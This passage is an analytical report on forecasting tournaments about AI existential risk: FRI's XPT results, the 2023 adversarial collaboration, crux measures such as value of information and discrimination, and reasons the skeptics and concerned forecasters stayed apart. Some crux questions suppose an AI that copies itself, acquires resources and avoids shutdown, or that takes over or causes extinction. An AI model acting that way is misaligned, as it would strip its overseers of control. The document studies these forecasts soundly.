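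Many participants also dropped out. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. That would leave about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts by the final stage, a ratio of almost two to one. This imbalance may have put more pressure on the experts to lower their forecasts than on the superforecasters to raise theirs.

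Dropouts make it harder to measure how much people changed their forecasts. The final medians for AI include 88 superforecasters, more than the number who finished, so they seem to include the last forecasts of people who had left. This keeps the medians from shifting just because certain people quit, but it also means that some "final" forecasts came from people who never heard the other side's arguments. Karger doesn't think this matters much, because those who left were probably unlikely to change their minds anyway.

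### Who predicted the others best

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Hadshar reports the medians for the top fifth of each group:

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | Everyone | Best predictors of others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI specialists | 3% | 0.24% |

The best predictors can't have simply assumed that others agreed with them. Someone who assumed this would predict best if their own forecast was close to the groups' medians of 0.38% and 3%, but the best predictors' own medians were below both. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

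If people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to predict events well, this is a reason to favor the lower forecasts. But superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may just know each other's opinions. The top fifth of the AI specialists was also only five people.

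### Does anyone mean 3%?

Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, and FRI found that how it asked about them could affect the answers more than anything else. In a separate survey, several hundred members of the public gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 2%, between the superforecasters' answer and the specialists'. When FRI showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities and asked again, their median fell to one in 30 million.

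That is a factor of 600,000, and nobody had told them anything about AI. Some of them may have understood for the first time how large 2% is. But in a follow-up, when FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest number still on it, so they may have meant only that extinction from AI was very unlikely.

As of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI hadn't tried this on superforecasters or experts. The format would probably affect them less, since superforecasters use probabilities all the time and many of the experts had thought about these risks for years. But the two groups' forecasts for AI differ by a factor of only eight. If the format changed the experts' answers by a factor of ten and didn't change the superforecasters', it could account for the whole gap.

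### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's short-run questions, on topics including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. FRI reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

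Both groups badly underestimated AI. Three of the questions asked about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test language models on mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. These are the average probabilities each group had given to what happened:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
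|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Climate technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than both groups had forecast. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

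The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, or better than about 84% of the participants if scores follow a bell curve. This shows that averaging is worth doing. But the forecasters had all been through a tournament built around discussion, and FRI had no comparison group that worked alone throughout, so the result doesn't show what the discussion added.

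Individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median forecast may have beaten the first rule, but it didn't beat the second. The rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would also look very accurate on human extinction until an extinction happened.

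### Which camp is right about 2100?

The short-run results didn't help answer this, although FRI had hoped they would. The correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their forecasts of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One reason is that the two camps had made similar short-run forecasts. FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-run questions on which their medians differed much. When two people give nearly the same forecasts, no outcome can make one look much better than the other. Karger said in 2024 that the results would probably be muddled for this reason.

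The four AI questions are an exception, and they favor the worried side. The experts gave what happened between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the four results are not independent evidence, because much of each is explained by language models improving faster than people expected. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, while the fair figure is much lower, perhaps closer to 3 to 1.

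It is also evidence about how fast AI improves, which is a different question from whether AI will kill everyone. A superforecaster who now expects very capable AI decades sooner should raise their forecast of extinction. But when superforecasters were asked after the tournament to assume such AI by 2070, they raised it only to about 1%, while the AI specialists are at 6%. We can't learn from test scores who is right about the remaining difference, which is about how people and AI systems will behave once the systems are that capable.

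Humanity's survival to the end of 2030 won't be strong evidence either, since it would favor the superforecasters' 0.0001% over the specialists' 0.02% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002. Other questions that resolve in 2030 may provide stronger evidence. Experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

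Averaging can't settle the disagreement about AI extinction as it did for the short-run questions, where many individual errors canceled out. The extinction forecasts differ systematically between two groups, so the median depends on how many people FRI recruited from each. Because 88 superforecasters and only 29 AI specialists answered, the median would have been a superforecaster's forecast even if every specialist had given a higher number than every superforecaster.

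A decision-maker may do better to keep the two forecasts separate. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether speeding up science is worth the risk that it will help people engineer deadly viruses. Clancy's estimate of the yearly extinction risk from such technology is 140 times as high when based on the experts' forecasts as when based on the superforecasters'. Faster science looks good with the superforecasters' numbers unless one puts an extremely high value on humanity's long-run future, but with the experts' numbers, in one version of the model, it isn't worth the risk if that future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare. Averaging the forecasts would have hidden the fact that the answer depends on which group one believes.

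## Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with fewer people and a single main question. This time it used *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle or explain their dispute. The procedure comes from science, where opponents can usually run an experiment.

### Two psychologists and a bank teller

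In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested competing claims about how people judge an imaginary woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

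Daniel Kahneman thought people make this mistake because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" partly caused it. If you invite "friends and colleagues" to a party, you invite everyone in either group, and some people may read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way.

They agreed to test a phrase that Hertwig considered clearer, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that the mistake would disappear with this wording, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Different people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, and in the first experiment everyone also made an estimate for one unrelated job. Each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed the unrelated job, while Kahneman added five other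 categories and had people rank them all first. These are the average estimates:

| | First experiment | Hertwig's experiment | Kahneman's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| With "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| With "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second, a result Kahneman called a complete surprise. They published the results together, but each wrote a separate discussion. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid the mistake under some conditions, but they still disagreed about why. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They again found the mistake in the Linda problem, and found no support for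 Hertwig's explanation.

Mellers and colleagues also drew up rules for other opponents. Both sides should say beforehand which results would change their minds, and the arbiter should write this down so that nobody misremembers it later. They should expect the first study to be inconclusive. They should also agree in advance to publish together, and if one side backs out, the arbiter can publish with the other. (An *Erratum* (2001) conceded that the method wasn't new, since Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.)

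Psychologists still use the method. In a recent example, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought together opponents in a dispute about how much members of minority groups stand out.

### When there is no experiment to run

Forecasters who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 can look for a crux, which is a question whose answer would change at least one forecaster's probability of a catastrophe. No experiment can show within a few years who is right, but if the crux resolves by 2030, they can learn something well before 2100.

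Hertwig and Kahneman predicted what students would write on a questionnaire, and Mellers could check their predictions against the answers. A forecaster who says "my probability would rise from 10% to 30% if that happened" is instead predicting their own future opinion, which can be checked only after the event happens, if it ever does.

### The 2023 study

The study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

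The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, from XPT participants who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them. The institute expected the concerned group to give probabilities above 10%, but two members started at 4% and 9%.

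The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk. Over the next eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. Most skeptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

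| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved toward the other side.

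Many participants didn't attribute their changed forecasts to the arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited reactions to AI or the prospect of regulation, and they account for about 70% of the group's total reduction. One of these three lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%. The discussions might have prompted another to consider regulation, since that participant only began to do so during the study.

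With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest forecast. The same concerned participant was sixth at the start, with 25%, and at the end, with 20%, so the five-point drop in the median reflects one person's change. This participant lowered their forecast because people were taking the risk more seriously than the participant had expected.

One concerned participant did credit the discussions with lowering their forecast from 65% to 55%. They had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without quickly killing everyone. That outcome isn't necessarily good, but it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe under the study's definition.

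### Value of information

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organizers turned 33 of the best into questions and asked participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each one. They also asked for about an hour's work on each of four questions that were more polished. For every question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and their probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated what each person's probability of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

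They used two measures to compare the questions. *Value of information* is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve their forecast on the main question. It uses log loss, the accuracy score from Schneider and Schramm's experiment with language models. A forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at p expects a log loss of

L(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If they give the crux a probability of c, and would move to p₁ after a "yes" and p₀ after a "no", then

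value of information = L(p) − [c × L(p₁) + (1 − c) × L(p₀)]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose forecast is 25% and who finds a crux with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower their forecast to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

At 25%, the participant expects a log loss of 0.562. The expected loss falls to 0.232 if the crux resolves "yes" but rises to 0.608 if it resolves "no", because the participant is then less sure than before. The average is 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608 = 0.533, so the value of information is 0.029. That is about 5% of the 0.562 the participant would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

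The best question was worth about this much to the median concerned participant and 9.5% to the median skeptic. Both figures are probably too high, because they take each person's best result from 37 questions, most of which got only ten minutes of thought. When everyone in a group has to use the same question, the best one that resolves by 2030 is worth 2.4% to the median concerned participant and 1.2% to the median skeptic.

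A question can also have no value to a forecaster, if the answer would not change their forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, a participant called Eve (all names are aliases) gives a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but Eve's probability of catastrophe is 3% whether or not this happens. Six questions, including whether the US government will require AI systems to pass tests before release, had no value to the median person in either group.

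The table shows some of the other questions:

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
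| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel math problems | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

(Each number is a separate median, so the rows don't average out exactly.)

For each group, the most valuable question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers changed theirs, the median skeptic's forecast would not change at all.

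Both groups thought the math result was unlikely. Alexander reports that AI has since solved a Millennium Problem, which presumably counts. But this should hardly affect the groups' views on catastrophe, according to their own forecasts, so the result is a poor crux even though it was unexpected.

Skeptics could never have expected their forecasts to move far. Someone with a forecast of 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

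### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer together. *Value of discrimination* measures how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by asking how much each person's expected log score would improve if they adopted the other's forecast and the other was right. For forecasts a and b, these two gains add up to

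disagreement = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

The value of discrimination is two people's current disagreement minus their average disagreement after they learn the answer to the crux. The two may give the crux different probabilities, so the researchers weight its two possible answers using the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which is the logarithmic pool again. A positive value means the two should converge, and a negative value means they should move apart.

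Suppose Alice puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%. Their crux is whether artificial general intelligence is coming. Alice is 99% sure that it is and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't, so the pooled probability is 50%. If they learned that it was coming, both would put the probability of catastrophe at 60%. If they learned that it wasn't, Bob would say 0.4%, while Alice would stay at 60% for other reasons. Their disagreement is 2.95 now, and would be 0 after a "yes" and 3.53 after a "no", for an average of 1.77. Resolving this excellent crux should therefore remove 40% of their disagreement on average.

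The best real crux did much worse. It was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. This question should bring 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant closer together than any other question would. No other question ranked first for more than seven pairs.

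The median pair on this question was Blake, a skeptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the expected gap falls from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points by applying the 5.35% fall in the logarithmic measure to the original gap. Averaging the two possible gaps directly, using the pooled probability of 22% for a "yes", gives about 21.7. By either method, the best crux that 22 people found in eight weeks should close the gap by about one percentage point.

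If evaluators find these abilities by 2030, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would hardly change. Most of the expected convergence comes from Yael worrying less if evaluators don't find them, rather than from both moving toward the middle.

### Why the expected gap is so hard to shrink

If two people agree on how likely a crux is, they can't expect it to bring them closer together, at least in percentage points.

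Suppose both give the crux a probability of c. The concerned person is at a now, and would be at a₁ after a "yes" and a₀ after a "no". The skeptic is at b, and would be at b₁ or b₀. Nobody can expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction on average, so

a = c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀

b = c × b₁ + (1 − c) × b₀

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

a − b = c × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c) × (a₀ − b₀)

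The left side of the equation is the current gap. If the concerned person's forecast stays higher whatever the answer is, the right side is the expected gap afterward, so the expected gap equals the current one. If one answer would put the skeptic's forecast higher, that difference is negative in the equation, but the gap is its absolute value, so the expected gap is larger than the current one.

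The concerned participant at 25% would move to 6.2% after a "yes" and 29.7% after a "no". Suppose the same crux would move a skeptic from 1% to 3.37% after a "yes" or 0.41% after a "no", and both think a "yes" has a 20% chance. The gap between them is now 24 points. A "yes" would narrow it to 2.8 points, and a "no" would widen it to 29.3. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, which is still 24 points. In the researchers' logarithmic measure, expected disagreement would grow by about 30%.

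So a crux can have a positive value of discrimination only if the two people disagree about how likely it is. Yael gives the METR finding a 31.5% chance, which leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points. Blake gives it 15%, which lowers the expected gap to 20.9. The reported convergence comes from using a pooled probability lower than Yael's, which assumes that Yael is probably somewhat too pessimistic about 2030.

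The same thing can make a good question look divisive. On whether the alignment researchers will halve their estimates, the median pair was Riley, who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, who put it at 0.0000001%. Riley gives the halving a 20% chance and would drop to 15% if it happened, while Claire gives it a 1% chance and wouldn't move. The pooled probability is about 5%, so the calculation gives most weight to the outcome where the halving doesn't happen and Riley becomes more worried. The expected gap therefore grows from 30 to about 33 points.

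Short-run questions help so little because two sides can expect to converge only where their predictions about the next few years differ, and the most and least worried participants in the XPT made similar short-run forecasts. Several cruxes together might help more than a single crux, but the researchers didn't ask how people would react to combinations of answers.

### Do people know what would change their minds?

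Both measures assume that people can predict how they would react to an event, and the study gives some reason to doubt this. One question was whether AI would cause a disaster that killed at least 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by one ten times as large. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned participants gave a median probability of 37% for existential catastrophe if this happened. When they spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast without the disasters. One person said 90% and another said 6%.

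A lower number could make sense, since a big enough disaster might frighten governments into acting. But a measure of what would change people's minds isn't very reliable if another 50 minutes of thought can reverse the direction of the change.

The concerned participants also mostly didn't expect particular AI policies to change their forecasts much. Yet in the same two months, some of them lowered their forecasts because governments and the public were paying more attention. Perhaps general attention affects their forecasts more than any one policy does, or perhaps they are bad at predicting what would change their forecasts, which most people have never practiced.

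### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes. At a participant's suggestion, they surveyed everyone about AI causing extinction, cutting the human population by at least half, or pushing average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale:

| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned, median | Skeptics, median |
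|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The periods don't add up to the totals because medians don't have to.)

The concerned group expected nearly all the danger to come in this century, while the skeptics spread it over the millennium. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%.

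Widening the set of outcomes brought the two groups' forecasts closer together than lengthening the period did. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Extending the deadline by more than nine centuries then reduced the ratio to 1.3.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study made a similar point. The commenter broadly shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction misleading.

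Both groups also estimated the probability that AI would kill most people, rather than nearly everyone, by causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. This is still a big disagreement, but much smaller than the one about existential catastrophe.

The two groups may also disagree about what will go wrong, which the 40% and 30% totals would not show. People who agree on a total can still want to prevent different disasters. For this century, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction, and the skeptics gave 0.02%. But the skeptics gave a higher chance, 4% against 2%, that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in well-being.

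## Why the two sides did not converge

Participants in the XPT and the 2023 study had about six months in total to argue about AI risk, and few changed their minds much. Researchers and participants have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Some explain only why the two sides started far apart, not why the arguments had so little effect.

### Too little engagement

The two sides may have failed to converge because they hardly talked. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many XPT participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The participants who were worried about AI may also have been out of practice at answering skeptics. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress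 was hype, and that he was unprepared to answer them.

Several participants described the tournament in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a written comment thread, and kept wanting to set up calls. Another spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the details. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose notes often seemed hasty, and thought teams of three to five would have worked better.

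If these were the main problems, the 2023 study should have brought the sides much closer. It covered one topic, involved far fewer people and included about 35 hour-long moderated video calls. Moderators stepped in when the written debate turned combative. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, yet the skeptics' median had risen by only 0.02 percentage points.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation, which seems fair, since misunderstanding can't be the main problem if people can state the view they reject. But everyone in the study got the same treatment, so the study can't isolate the effect of the extra contact. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, but nobody has tried that, so there isn't much evidence against it either.

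### Different expectations about the next few years

If two people disagree about 2100 only because they disagree about 2030, they should agree once both assume the same events by 2030. The 2023 study tested this with its conditional forecasts, and the answer to the best question would have removed only about a twentieth of the typical pair's disagreement.

The two sides were also unsure about different things. The questions whose answers would most change the concerned participants' forecasts were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. For the skeptics, these questions were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. A breakthrough in alignment research might therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the skeptics' views. Evidence about near-term economic effects, which people often bring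 up in these debates, would do little to change either group's forecasts.

This is fairly good evidence that short-run expectations were not the main cause, at least for the questions participants thought of. But the evidence depends on participants correctly predicting their own reactions, which they had trouble doing.

### Different starting assumptions

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from an earlier arrival of a more intelligent species, when humans spread across the world and large mammals died out on most continents.

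Comparing AI to a new species and comparing it to electricity are both reasonable places to start, and each side can accept the other's facts without changing its forecast much. Evidence can still matter. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out when humans arrived. But forecasters first have to decide which comparison fits AI better, and they can't settle that from the history of mammals.

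The groups also differed in how far they trusted arguments with many steps. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires five events to happen in sequence. A forecaster who gives each event a 72.5% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a total probability of 20%, while one who gives each event 26% gets 0.12%. These totals match the two groups' final medians, although the forecasters in the study may not have reasoned this way.

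If the skeptic adopts the concerned forecaster's 72.5% for one step, the skeptic's forecast rises from 0.12% to 0.33%. If the concerned forecaster instead adopts the skeptic's probability for one step, their forecast falls from 20% to 7.2%. So two people can spend weeks settling one step and still be very far apart.

A skeptic may also understand the case for AI risk perfectly, find every step plausible, and still give a low probability, because long arguments about the future have often left something out. In the 2023 study, the skeptics typically didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their forecasts.

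If people disagree about how fragile the world is, they should disagree about other dangers too. They did in the XPT, where participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Some people may simply give higher estimates for every risk, but the groups' agreement about asteroids counts against that.

This explanation has more support than the first two, but it is vaguer. Researchers can easily end up using "worldview" to mean whatever disagreement is left after they have ruled out everything else.

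### What the arguments are about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. They paired optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for the premises on which each pair's reasoning conflicted. They counted a conflict as a "root" if it didn't depend on another conflict.

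| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

In one pair, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that a self-modifying system could improve too quickly for any safeguard to contain it and that humanity would get no second chance. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

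This fits the 2023 study, where the sides differed over questions whose answers a forecaster can't look up: how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The low share for facts means less than it seems to. Many factual premises are things nobody would dispute, such as Yampolskiy's point that perpetual motion machines are impossible. The models also had to fill in unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions in the full collection, and the premises speakers most often left unstated were about values. And the reasons people give on a podcast may not be the ones that convinced them.

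### Looking for confirmation

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. That risk is lower for forecasts about 2100 than for forecasts about next year, because they can't be checked for decades.

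Karger and colleagues note that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

Both findings have innocent explanations. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding could arise because people reasonably use their own opinion as a clue to what others think, and someone whose colleagues are all worried about AI will overestimate how worried others are.

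The evidence also covers only one side. A superforecaster who says 0.01% is as unlikely to be held to account in 2100 as a specialist who says 30%, and may be just as selective about evidence. Bayesians also don't have to converge if they disagree about what the evidence means.

An experiment could separate these readings. The organizers could pay a random half of the participants for their long-run forecasts through reciprocal scoring and the rest a flat fee. If people were mainly indulging themselves because nobody was checking, the scored group's forecasts should be closer together. But they might also be closer because people were writing down what they expected others to say.

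### Who took part, and team loyalty

One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the XPT attracted an odd set of experts. Superforecasters already enter forecasting tournaments, but spending dozens of hours on one is strange for an AI researcher. Those who agreed may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter proposed checking this with personality tests, which would be easy to do.

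There is some evidence that the choice of experts matters. The median AI specialist in the XPT gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave 5% for a similar question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In percentage points, that is closer to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% than to the specialists' 12%. The later figure was lower even though AI had advanced enormously in between. The difference in who was on the two panels probably accounts for much of the gap.

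Recruitment can explain why two groups start far apart, but it doesn't usually explain why they stay apart. The 2023 study is an exception because its skeptics came from the XPT, where months of argument had already failed to persuade them. Skeptics who had never heard the arguments might have moved more.

Team loyalty may also have kept the two sides from converging. One XPT participant wondered whether "strong team identities" had made both sides stubborn. This is plausible because superforecasters and experts spent a whole stage in separate groups before they met. But the evidence is one participant's impression, and a proper test would randomly assign some people to mixed teams from the start.

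The 2023 study gives some reason to doubt that loyalty was the main problem. It relied heavily on one-to-one calls, and several skeptics weren't attached to their label. One put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because they considered themselves concerned too. Another said that for the skeptics "a 1% risk is a high risk."

Both groups' answers about cruxes showed that they expected to change their minds if their own peers did. This might be deference, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it is more likely that people trust their peers' reasoning. If someone you consider sensible changes their mind, they have probably learned something.

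### Trouble with tiny probabilities

The two sides' numbers might also differ more than their beliefs do. In the institute's public survey, the median estimate for extinction from AI fell to one in 30 million when the survey both added a list of rare events and asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage.

Commenters on the announcement disagreed about which change mattered. One argued that people associate percentages with ordinary events like elections, and odds with lotteries, so "0.1%" sounds low while "one in a thousand" sounds high. Another suspected that the list of rare events made the difference. They discussed testing this by showing people similar examples in either percentages or odds.

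An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected XPT participants less than the public. But nobody has measured its effect on the participants, and a tenfold drop in the experts' answers alone would close the gap.

However, the format for writing probabilities can't explain all of the disagreement, because the camps also disagree on questions that don't involve tiny probabilities. In the 2023 study, their median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future were four centuries apart.

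Still, the two sides may disagree less about what to do than their forecasts suggest. One skeptic in the study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both are far too high.

### Whom arguments move

Arguments about AI risk do change some people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

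Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered both times. Their average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How much people moved depended on what they had already heard:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
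|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

An argument has little effect on someone who has already taken it into account, so one would expect this pattern from sensible people. This would also explain why the concerned group in the 2023 study, who knew the debate well, rarely attributed their changes to arguments. The fall among experts is weak evidence because it comes from only two people.

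The study has weaknesses. The speaker was one of its two authors, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some people may have felt they ought to be more worried afterward. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. Newcomers also don't always move toward the worried side. If many superforecasters in the XPT were new to the arguments, as Alexander suspected, the fall in their median counts against generalizing from this study.

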